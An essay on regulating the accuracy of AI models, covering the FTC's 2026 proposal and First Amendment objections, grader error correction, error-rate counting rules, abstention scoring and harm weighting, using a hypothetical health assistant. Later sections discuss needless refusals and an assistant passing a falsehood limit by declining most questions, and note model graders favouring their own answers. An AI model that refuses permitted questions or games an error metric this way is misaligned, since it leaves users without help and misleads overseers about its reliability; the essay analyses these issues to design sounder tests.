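If a regulator chooses the reference answers, the government is officially deciding what is true. Many commenters, including groups that often disagree, raised this worry about the FTC's July 2026 proposal to treat concealed ideological distortion of AI outputs as deception. The libertarian Cato Institute describes the commission as "assuming the role of an arbiter of truth". The free-market R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the FTC's concern about state AI laws but warns against "algorithmic speech policing".

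The civil-liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation imagine the same policy for newspapers. One that put ideology before accuracy would have to change its editing or print a disclaimer that satisfied a federal agency. The groups add that a future commission could use this power against a model's answers on vaccine safety or climate science.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) focus instead on the FTC's attempt to override state laws. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. These objections apply to this particular proposal and would not rule out a well-designed test of truthfulness.

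Medicine is subject to political pressure. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added a statement to its website saying that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. This reversed the agency's long-held position and contradicted a large body of research. If the health assistant's reference answers had come from that website, the answer marked as correct would have changed when the website did.

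#### The First Amendment argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars the government from restricting speech because of its content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' selection of posts as protected expression and held that the government may not "un-bias" private speech. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, argues that AI developers make similar editorial choices when they decide what a model may state and which sources it may rely on. Critics also argue that a rule about accuracy restricts content because applying it requires examining what the system stated.

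The First Amendment can protect a statement even if it is false. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down the law that made it a crime for a man to falsely claim he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. ICLE also draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that a suppressed opinion may turn out to be true. For example, pediatricians once advised parents to keep peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy, but later research found that early exposure helps prevent peanut allergy. Mill also argued that even a true belief becomes dogma if nobody may challenge it.

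The FTC has usually avoided judging the content of publications. Szóka and colleagues recall that in 2004 its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because the commission would have had to evaluate the news itself. The FTC has acted against publishers of health books, but for how they advertised the books. In 1967 it ruled against Rodale Press for promising readers that a book would help them prevent most diseases.

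A 2020 case against Agora Financial, the publisher of a book on diabetes, shows the boundary more exactly. The court declined to assess whether scientific evidence supported the book's medical claims, but it faulted the advertising for promising that the method had nothing to do with diet, when part of the method dealt only with diet. The advertising also called the method scientifically proven, with no evidence that anyone had tested it. If courts treat the health assistant like that book, a regulator could punish a company for falsely advertising an error rate below 2%, but might be unable to impose the 2% limit on the answers themselves.

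An author chooses each claim in a book, but no employee chooses a chatbot's hallucinated dose, and the company would gladly correct it, so it is hard to call the error an editorial decision. The FTC's proposal is weak on this point because it exempts hallucinations and targets deliberate choices, which most resemble editing. A limit on false answers would mostly catch hallucinations, but it would still be a rule about content, and ICLE argues that users have their own right to receive a chatbot's answers.

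The ACLU accepts that governments may regulate AI that helps make decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, housing and healthcare, because it regards these uses as conduct rather than speech. A system that decides which patients receive treatment would therefore be easier to regulate than one that answers patients' questions.

#### The FTC's reasoning

The FTC says its proposal would hold companies to what they lead customers to expect, which is "truthful and accurate outputs", according to a passage of the draft quoted by the law firm Reed Smith in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Under the proposal, a company's motive for misleading its customers would be irrelevant, and prominent disclosure would be a defence. The draft concedes that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw", but it treats as biased any system forced to put a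 single ideological objective above everything else.

Szóka and colleagues reply that the commission cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. They are right if the only evidence is the system's outputs, because someone must then decide which of them are distorted. They are less convincing if internal documents show that developers believed an answer was false and trained the model to give it anyway. The government could then use the company's own view as the standard instead of setting one.

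The critics also question whether companies have made such a promise. Sayyed (2026) argues that when an implied claim isn't evident from a company's own words, the FTC must find evidence of what consumers understand. ICLE points out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors warn users that outputs may be inaccurate. Requiring disclosure raises another constitutional problem. The government can require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a company's admission that it puts ideology before accuracy would be controversial.

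#### Narrower tests

Regulators could make abuse less likely by testing only settled questions. But someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and the change to the vaccine page shows that officials can declare a question open without new evidence. If regulators published their list of topics and sources before each round of testing, outsiders could at least see any tampering.

A test could also use several evaluators, such as a medical college, a foreign health agency and a panel chosen partly by the company. If all three must agree that an answer is false, a politically captured evaluator cannot fail a system alone, but it can block any fail and so protect falsehoods that suit its sponsors. Under majority rule, it would need another evaluator to agree with it to do either. Evans and colleagues also mention prediction markets, juries of ordinary people and open collaboration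 like Wikipedia's. For a medical test with a legal penalty, expert panels that publish their reasons seem the most defensible choice.

Evans and colleagues also propose judging overconfidence instead of the conclusion. An AI system could state any view if it hedged properly. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. An unqualified claim that moderate drinking protects the heart would fail, as would an unqualified denial, but either would pass with a fair account of the dispute. The evaluator would need to know how much experts disagree, which a survey could establish, but would not have to decide who is right.

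This approach encourages caveats, and users may learn to ignore them as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect developers to limit caveats because users find them irritating. That is probably too optimistic if a company is fined for each overconfident answer but not for tedious ones.

These changes make a truth test fairer but don't fully answer the First Amendment objection. The false claim in *Alvarez* was unambiguous and the Court still protected it, so limiting a test to settled questions may not be enough. Judging overconfidence still means examining what the system stated. American regulators have a stronger legal position when the government is the customer, since even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that it may generally choose what speech it buys. The three groups also say benchmarks can help support claims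 that companies make voluntarily. ZwillGen similarly wants the FTC to ask what a company claimed about its system and whether the company can prove it.

The First Amendment does not bind regulators outside the United States. European law also protects expression, but it generally allows more restrictions to protect health, and Chinese regulators face no comparable constraint in practice. Regulators in Europe and China could therefore impose the 2% limit directly more easily, and the public would then depend much more on the independence of whoever writes the reference answers.

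## Grading answers and correcting for the grader's mistakes

Once testers have reference answers, they need to compare the assistant's answers with them. A sample of 1,000 answers can contain more than 10,000 separate claims, so testers usually leave most of this work to a language model. But a model that misjudges 3% of answers has a higher error rate than the 2% limit set for the health assistant, and its mistakes affect the assistant's measured error rate.

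### Four kinds of grader

Experts have the most authority, but they are slow and make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts spent over 400 hours labeling 944 claims from long research reports, about 25 minutes per claim. The researchers had mixed in claims whose correct labels they already knew, and PhD-level specialists working alone in their own fields got only 60.8% of those right. About four in five of these hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists probably missed errors more often than they flagged correct claims as wrong. Most health questions should be easier to check, but physicians disagree about those too. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians graded the same 79 answers about patient records, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and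 1 is perfect agreement).

Trained annotators cost less. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid three professionals to judge each of 1,913 claims, at about $7.50 per claim. The answers they studied contained 11 claims on average, so judging 1,000 of the health assistant's answers at that price would cost about $85,000. Tone can also sway annotators. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which an assertive style skewed how many factual errors people noticed.

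A model that compares each answer with a reference answer is far cheaper. Using models to label all the claims in *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual dataset, cost about $50. Such graders are also very consistent on short answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two different models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was slightly lower on the longer medical answers in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where a model and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 grading criteria.

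If there is no reference answer, a model can search for evidence itself. Huang and colleagues' search agent judged 83.4% of their test claims correctly. It cost an estimated $1.16 per claim, or roughly $13,000 for 1,000 answers with 11 claims each. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. SAFE, the Google DeepMind checker that did well on simpler claims, judged only 55.9% correctly.

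Much of the difficulty in checking a claim is finding the evidence. When Niwa and colleagues gave six models the passage that settled each claim, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When the models had to find the evidence among up to ten web pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was 67% accurate on the direct answers and 77% accurate on the supplementary claims. Errors on direct answers are more serious because a patient is most likely to act on those answers.

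### How grading errors distort the rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of false answers it catches, and its specificity is the share of true answers it accepts. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, measured both on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an assistant at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Physicians classed 357 of the assistant's responses as incorrect, including incomplete ones, and 928 as correct. The model grader flagged 322 of the incorrect responses, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and accepted 878 of the correct ones, a specificity of 94.6%. (Collaco and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat a correct response as the positive case.)

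Let *p* be the true share of false answers, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the false answers, which contributes *p* × Se to the observed rate. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the true answers, which contributes (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp). The observed error rate is therefore

p_obs = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp).

Suppose the health assistant's true error rate is 1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are false, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 true answers. The observed error rate is 387 in 10,000, or about 3.9%, so an assistant with half the permitted error rate fails the test. The table shows the observed rate the same grader would produce for other assistants.

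| True rate of false answers | Observed rate | Share of flagged answers that are really false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 93% |

When falsehoods are rare, even a small share of true answers wrongly marked false outnumbers the real falsehoods. With this grader, an assistant that never stated a falsehood would still fail. But when 30% of answers are false, the false alarms and the missed falsehoods nearly cancel out.

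The Mayo Clinic results show that a grader can look more reliable than it would be in a compliance test. The grader estimated that 28.9% of responses were incorrect, very close to the physicians' 27.8%. If it judged individual responses just as accurately for an assistant that was truly incorrect 1% of the time, it would report about 6.2%.

A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If it flagged only 60% of false answers and almost no true ones, an assistant that gave false answers 3% of the time would score about 1.9% and pass.

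Overall agreement with experts does not reveal either fault. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians agreed on 96% of one set of 228 sentences from medical summaries. But one marked 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other marked 6, and they agreed on only 4 of these. The model grader in *Compositional Reasoning Depth* matched the physicians' majority verdict on 96.2% of all items but on only 73% of hallucinations. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

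### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for *p* gives the true rate:

*p* = (p_obs + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

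The correction works only if the grader is as accurate on the test answers as it was on the answers used to measure its accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a grader much like the one in the example (sensitivity 87.1%, specificity 96.8%) and lists this assumption as a limitation. In medicine the assumption is doubtful, because some errors are harder to spot than others. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted errors in clinical material and found that model graders were good at detecting wrong doses and units but much worse with misreported clinical values. A grader whose sensitivity was measured mainly on wrong doses could miss many of an assistant's other mistakes.

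Testers also have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human-graded answers. If the grader accepts 970 of 1,000 answers that experts identified as true, its real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to 98%. At 96%, the corrected rate in the example falls below zero, and at 98% it is about 2.1%. This uncertainty alone is enough to leave the verdict open, however many answers the machine grades.

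*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the sampling error from testing a limited number of questions. It also shows how to divide the human grading between true and false answers. For the health assistant, its rule implies grading roughly 14 true answers for every false one, because errors in the estimated specificity affect the result far more than errors in the estimated sensitivity.

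*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the measured rate. With the example's grader, a true rate of 2% corresponds to an observed rate of 4.74%. The method sets the pass mark below 4.74% to allow for uncertainty about the grader and for sampling error. If experts grade 1,000 answers, the machine grades 10,000, and the regulator accepts a 5% risk of a false pass, the pass mark is about 3.75%. The assistant with a true rate of 1% has an expected observed rate of 3.87%, so it would still fail more often than not.

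Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small set of human grades with a large set of machine grades. In its basic form, the tester takes the share of answers the machine marked false in the large set and subtracts the amount by which the machine overstated that share in the small set. If the machine marks 3.9% of answers false in the large set and 3.8% in the small set, but experts find only 1.0% false in the small set, the estimate is 3.9% − 2.8% = 1.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which gives the machine's grades less weight when they are less informative. Lee and colleagues point out that the basic method is biased if false answers are more common in one set than in the other, so the small set should be a random sample of the test.

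These methods make the estimate less biased, but they gain little precision from a grader whose false alarms outnumber the real errors. At a true error rate of 1%, expert grades of 1,000 random answers would, on their own, give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Using those grades to correct an unlimited number of machine grades with the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a margin of about 1.2 points. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the machine's specificity would have to be about 99.3% before the corrected rate became more precise than the expert-only rate. PPI++ does better, but with this grader, 1,000 expert grades would give only about as much precision as 1,250 would without the machine.

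### Having people check the flagged answers

It is more efficient to have the machine sort the answers and people judge them. In the example, experts would review all 387 flagged answers and confirm 90 as false. They would also check a random 1,000 of the 9,613 answers the machine accepted, and on average find about one more falsehood. If they found exactly one, the error rate among the 10,000 answers would almost certainly be below 1.5%. This would take fewer than 1,400 expert grades. The machine's false alarms would take up some of the experts' time but would no longer raise the assistant's measured error rate.

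In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used a model to check each claim in answers about heart disease against European guidelines. The model flagged 606 claims, which the researchers audited by hand. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and most of the rest came from differences between sources or between editions of a guideline. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts. The estimated share of missed errors was 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%, so a check of 100 claims is too small to support a 2% limit.

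*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) sets out rules that a regulator could adapt. People decide all adverse findings, a fixed 5% of cases never go to the grading model, and people blindly regrade a random 10% of the cases the model passes.

Seeing someone else's verdict can sway a grader. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists who had labelled a claim correctly switched to the wrong answer in about one case in six after seeing an AI agent's wrong verdict and its reasons. For a legal test, two experts should grade each answer without seeing the machine's verdict or each other's, and a third should settle any disagreement. This roughly doubles the cost of expert grading, but it measures how often the experts disagree.

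### Biases of model graders

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect, at nearly three places. Neither hiding the models' names nor removing the grading criteria prevented this. Longer answers also ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length, although some of them may really have been better.

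These were rankings of overall quality, and the researchers had not yet completed a comparison with physicians' judgments. A grader that prefers a familiar style may still reject a wrong dose. However, there is some evidence of bias in pass-or-fail grading. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT graders were modestly less likely to reject answers from models in their own family, after allowing for each grader's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. Reference answers probably help, because they leave less room for the grader's preferences. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, a Gemini grader with reference answers agreed with people about as well on Gemini's answers as on GPT-4o's.

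Graders' verdicts also depend on their instructions and the surrounding text. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, changing the prompt and the way the output was read raised GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts on long factual answers from 63% to 78%. Niwa and colleagues found that one small model labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with its evidence, but 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer, apparently because it treated the answer itself as evidence.

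### Who supplies the grader, and how to contest a verdict

A company could reasonably use its own grader to monitor its product every day. For a legal test, an independent tester should choose the grader, because the company could otherwise pick one that is lenient or that misses the same errors its product makes. At the Mayo Clinic, the assistant and its grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison with physicians made that acceptable for research, but a regulator would do better to require a grader from another model family. The tester should also fix the model version and the prompt before the test, and measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on answers from the assistant being tested, because figures from another company's product may not apply.

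The company needs to see each flagged answer, the reference or evidence against it and the reasons for the verdict. Appeals could follow Huang and colleagues' method for revising a benchmark. A challenger who disagrees with a label must submit evidence, an auditor compares it with the existing reasons, and any accepted change takes effect before scoring. After specialists reviewed agents' evidence this way for three rounds, label accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%.

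In a legal test, the company would appeal only the verdicts that hurt it. Successful appeals would remove false alarms, but nobody would have a reason to report falsehoods the grader missed, so the measured rate of falsehoods could only fall. The regulator would have to correct for this by having experts check a random sample of accepted answers and adding the missed errors to the rate. The same auditors should decide both the appeals and the sampled answers, without knowing which side raised each case.

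## Turning graded answers into an error rate

Two testers can agree on every grade and still report different error rates, because a rate also depends on what they count and what they divide by. Suppose the health assistant receives 1,000 questions and declines 200. Each of its 800 answers contains 10 claims, and experts find a total of 24 false claims across 18 answers. Four of those 18 answers could cause severe harm. Another 42 answers contain no false claims but include a claim that the experts can neither confirm nor refute.

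| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 24 / 8,000 | 0.3% |
| Answers with a false claim, as a share of all questions | 18 / 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Answers with a false claim, as a share of all answers | 18 / 800 | 2.25% |
| Answers with a false or unsupported claim, as a share of all answers | 60 / 800 | 7.5% |
| Answers with a severely harmful falsehood, as a share of all answers | 4 / 800 | 0.5% |

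With a 2% limit, the assistant passes under three of these rules and fails under the other two. Its limit applies to "answers" that contain a "materially false statement", so the third rule seems to apply if refusals don't count as answers and all 18 falsehoods are material.

### Claims or answers

The claim-level rate is the number of false claims divided by the number of all claims. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has the same chance *q* of being false, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains a falsehood with probability

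1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each answer makes 20 claims and 1% of claims are false, about 18% of answers contain a falsehood. To meet a 2% limit on such answers, only about 0.1% of claims can be false.

Das and colleagues report both rates for their eight legal systems, along with a strict version that counts only claims the evidence contradicts, not those it merely fails to support. The table gives their results on the EU's data protection law. Half the systems find passages by matching keywords and half by similarity of meaning.

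| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate | Strict answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keywords | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4, keywords | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| Mixtral, keywords | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1, keywords | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5, meaning | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, meaning | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% |
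| Mixtral, meaning | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1, meaning | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |

Among the keyword systems, GPT-4 had a lower claim-level error rate than Mixtral, but 1.5 times as many of its answers contained a hallucination. One reason is that GPT-4 wrote longer answers. Each extra sentence is another chance for an answer to contain a hallucination, but extra sentences that are true lower the claim-level rate.

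The formula above does not reliably convert one rate into the other. GPT-5 with keyword search made 51 hallucinated claims on this law. If these had occurred independently in answers of average length, about 29% of its answers would have contained at least one. The actual share was 20%, because the answers varied in length and the errors tended to occur together. Half of the 30 faulty answers had one hallucinated claim, and the rest had two to five.

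Even the claim-level rate can be calculated in two ways. Das and colleagues appear to average each answer's share of hallucinated claims, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with twenty. The other way is to pool the claims from all answers, which their published counts allow us to do roughly. For GPT-5 with meaning-based search on the French-language civil code, pooling raises the rate from 4.9% to about 6.8%. For Llama 3.1 with keyword search, it lowers the rate from 17.9% to about 15%.

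The answer-level rate suits the health assistant better, because a patient acts on the whole answer and one wrong dose can outweigh nine correct sentences. Its main drawback is that it favours short answers, including those that leave out a necessary warning. It also understates the risk to someone who asks several questions. If errors are independent, a 2% answer-level rate gives a conversation of ten answers about an 18% chance of containing a falsehood.

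### Unsupported or false

GPT-5 with meaning-based search has the second-worst answer-level rate in the table and the best strict rate. Most of its hallucinated claims lacked support in the evidence, and some of those may have been true. The strict rate is therefore closer in principle to a rule against false statements.

The strict rates are too unreliable for a legal test. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested an automatic checker, probably the one behind the strict rates, on claims that a legal expert had labelled. The expert had found seven contradictions among the claims about data protection law. The checker's published accuracy implies that it flagged about 38 claims as contradictions and that only one of those flags was correct. It did better on claims about the civil code, finding 8 of 24 contradictions, but about 25 of its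 33 flags were wrong.

On the civil code, four of the eight systems have a strict answer-level rate higher than their general one, which should be impossible if every contradicted claim also counts as a hallucination. GPT-5 with keyword search, for example, has a general rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6%. This is probably because the general rate leaves out any claim that the reference answer or a retrieved passage supports, even if the checker finds a contradiction elsewhere. A regulator who wanted to count only false claims would need experts to sort the unsupported ones into true, false and unverifiable.

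### What to divide by

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) show how much the denominator matters. They gave four models 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability or a termination date. For each type, the model either reported the clause's content or said the contract had no such clause. A fifth model compared the reported content with the experts' version. Three runs produced almost 250,000 results.

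Their first measure takes the real clauses that a model found and gives the share whose content it got wrong. The second adds invented clauses to both the errors and the total. The last column below estimates the same errors as a share of all questions, using their published rates.

| Model | Wrong content, among real clauses found | Wrong or invented, among all clauses reported | Wrong or invented, among all questions |
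|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 65.5% | about 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 62.4% | about 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 63.6% | about 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 63.7% | about 20% |

The four models are within six points of each other on the first measure, where Gemini is best. Gemini is worst on the second because it invented a clause in 19% of the cases where the contract had none, compared with 8% for Llama. On the third measure, Llama goes from last to first, largely because it reported fewer clauses. It missed 18% of the clauses that were present, while Gemini missed 4.5%. A model that tells a lawyer a contract has no liability cap when it has one has also made a false statement. Counting those misses as errors narrows the gap between the two models, with error rates of about 26% for Llama and 30% for Gemini.

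The rates are high partly because the grading was strict. A model that reported the right liability cap but left out an exception got no credit. Yadav and Gurugubelli also relied on a single AI grader that they had not checked against human experts, so small differences between the models' rates mean little.

#### Errors by type

Error rates differ much more between types of clause than between models. On the first measure, the four models' error rates were 67% to 74% for clauses with amounts or thresholds, 65% to 74% for rights and obligations, 36% to 47% for simple facts such as which law governs the contract, and 29% to 35% for dates and periods. The comparison between obligations and dates is the most reliable, because obligations include 27 clause types and dates include 6, while amounts include only 5 and simple facts 3.

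Models with the same error rate can also make opposite kinds of error. GPT-5.2 and Qwen both made errors on 52% of the real clauses they found. GPT-5.2 added a condition that was not in the contract in 21% of its errors, while Qwen omitted a condition that was in the contract in 24% of its errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli measure this with a "Risk Direction Index", the share of errors that add a condition minus the share that omit one. It is +0.16 for GPT-5.2 and −0.20 for Qwen. The index doesn't capture most errors, because 62% to 71% of them concerned a clause's scope and had no clear direction.

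The equivalent errors for the health assistant would be inventing a reason not to take a medicine, which might deprive a patient of a useful treatment, or omitting a real one, which might lead to the patient being poisoned. A regulator could require companies to report both kinds of error, and error rates by subject, even if only the overall rate determines whether the assistant passes.

### Credit for not answering

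Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of all questions correctly, against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of them, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8% because it declined to answer most questions.

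Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence target, *t*, and telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. With this penalty, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini about −210. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, but the score now favors the model with fewer wrong answers, which is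 what a regulator cares about. AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

The scoring rule can also determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. In the *Nature* article's main experiment, a model answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

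Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does not ensure that it behaves accordingly. Four leading models of late 2025 declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so those models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Real users rarely state a penalty, so a compliance test should ask questions as users would and apply any penalty afterwards.

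A confidence target also differs from a limit on the error rate. A target of 98%, with a penalty of 49 points, applies to each question separately, while the health assistant's 2% limit applies to the average. Suppose the assistant has a 99.5% chance of being right on each of 900 questions and a 90% chance on each of another 100. If it answers them all, it should make about 14.5 errors, or 1.45%, and meet the limit. Under the 98% target, it would have to decline the 100 harder questions.

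A penalty score would be a poor pass mark for the opposite reason, because correct answers can make up for false ones. With a three-point penalty, an assistant that answers 970 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly scores 880. One that answers 700 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 290, scores 670. The first scores higher but exceeds the limit with an error rate of 3%, while the second meets it at 1.4%. The score is better suited to comparing products that have already met the limit.

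### A second limit, on needless refusals

Kalai and colleagues point out in their summary for OpenAI that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. An assistant that refuses every question would therefore meet a limit that counts only falsehoods.

Dividing false answers by the number of answers instead of the number of questions removes part of the problem. Suppose an assistant would give 40 false answers to 1,000 questions, and its developer makes it decline half the questions at random. It now gives about 20 false answers, which is 2% of the questions but still 4% of the answers. Declining lowers the error rate per answer only if the assistant tends to decline questions it would have got wrong. But the assistant could still pass by answering a few very easy questions and declining the rest.

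The rule therefore needs a second limit, on needless refusals. The Chinese drafters' document capped refusals of legitimate questions at 5%. Before the test, experts would mark the questions that a competent assistant should answer. If they mark 800 of the 1,000 and the assistant declines 60 of those, its needless refusal rate is 7.5%, which fails a 5% limit. The other 200 might ask for a diagnosis nobody could make from a short message, and declining those would not count against the assistant. Graders would also need a rule for replies that politely avoid the question. "Please see a doctor", with no other information, should probably count as a refusal if the user only asked how often to take a tablet.

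Refusals can do harm as well as waste time. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems' recommendations. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. The rate of severe harm from the health assistant's refusals is probably much lower than 37%, because the cases in the study had already seemed serious enough for a specialist, and a patient whom the assistant turns away can still call a doctor. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a refusal is safe.

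### Weighing errors by harm

The word "materially" in the health assistant's rule already weights errors crudely, counting any material falsehood as 1 and any trivial one as 0.

Wu and colleagues instead give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose one assistant gives 25 false answers in 1,000, all with mild consequences, and another gives 15, of which five are mild, five moderate and five severe. The first fails the 2% limit and the second passes. But the first has a weighted score of 25 and the second has 165 (5 + 40 + 120), so the assistant that passed looks far more dangerous.

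The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. An assistant with 20 moderate errors scores 160, and one with five severe and ten mild errors scores 130. If a moderate error counted for 5 points instead of 8, the first would score 100 and look safer than the second. Wu and colleagues chose their weights partly because those weights gave stable rankings, which is a reasonable basis for a benchmark but would not justify a fine.

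Graders also have to agree on how severe each error is. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had AI graders score the answers of 21 open models from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication). On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, individual AI graders reached 0.37 and individual human experts reached 0.66. The average of three experts was more reliable, at 0.85.

Wang's main finding is that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions, many of which were deliberately difficult. Towards the top of the severity scale, errors one point more severe were about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. These multiples come from a fitted curve, and a simpler comparison shows smaller differences. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, only four pairs differed by more than 1.5 percentage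 points in the proportion of their errors that were serious. The results are a good reason to report severity alongside the error rate, but they are weak evidence that the error rate alone is usually misleading.

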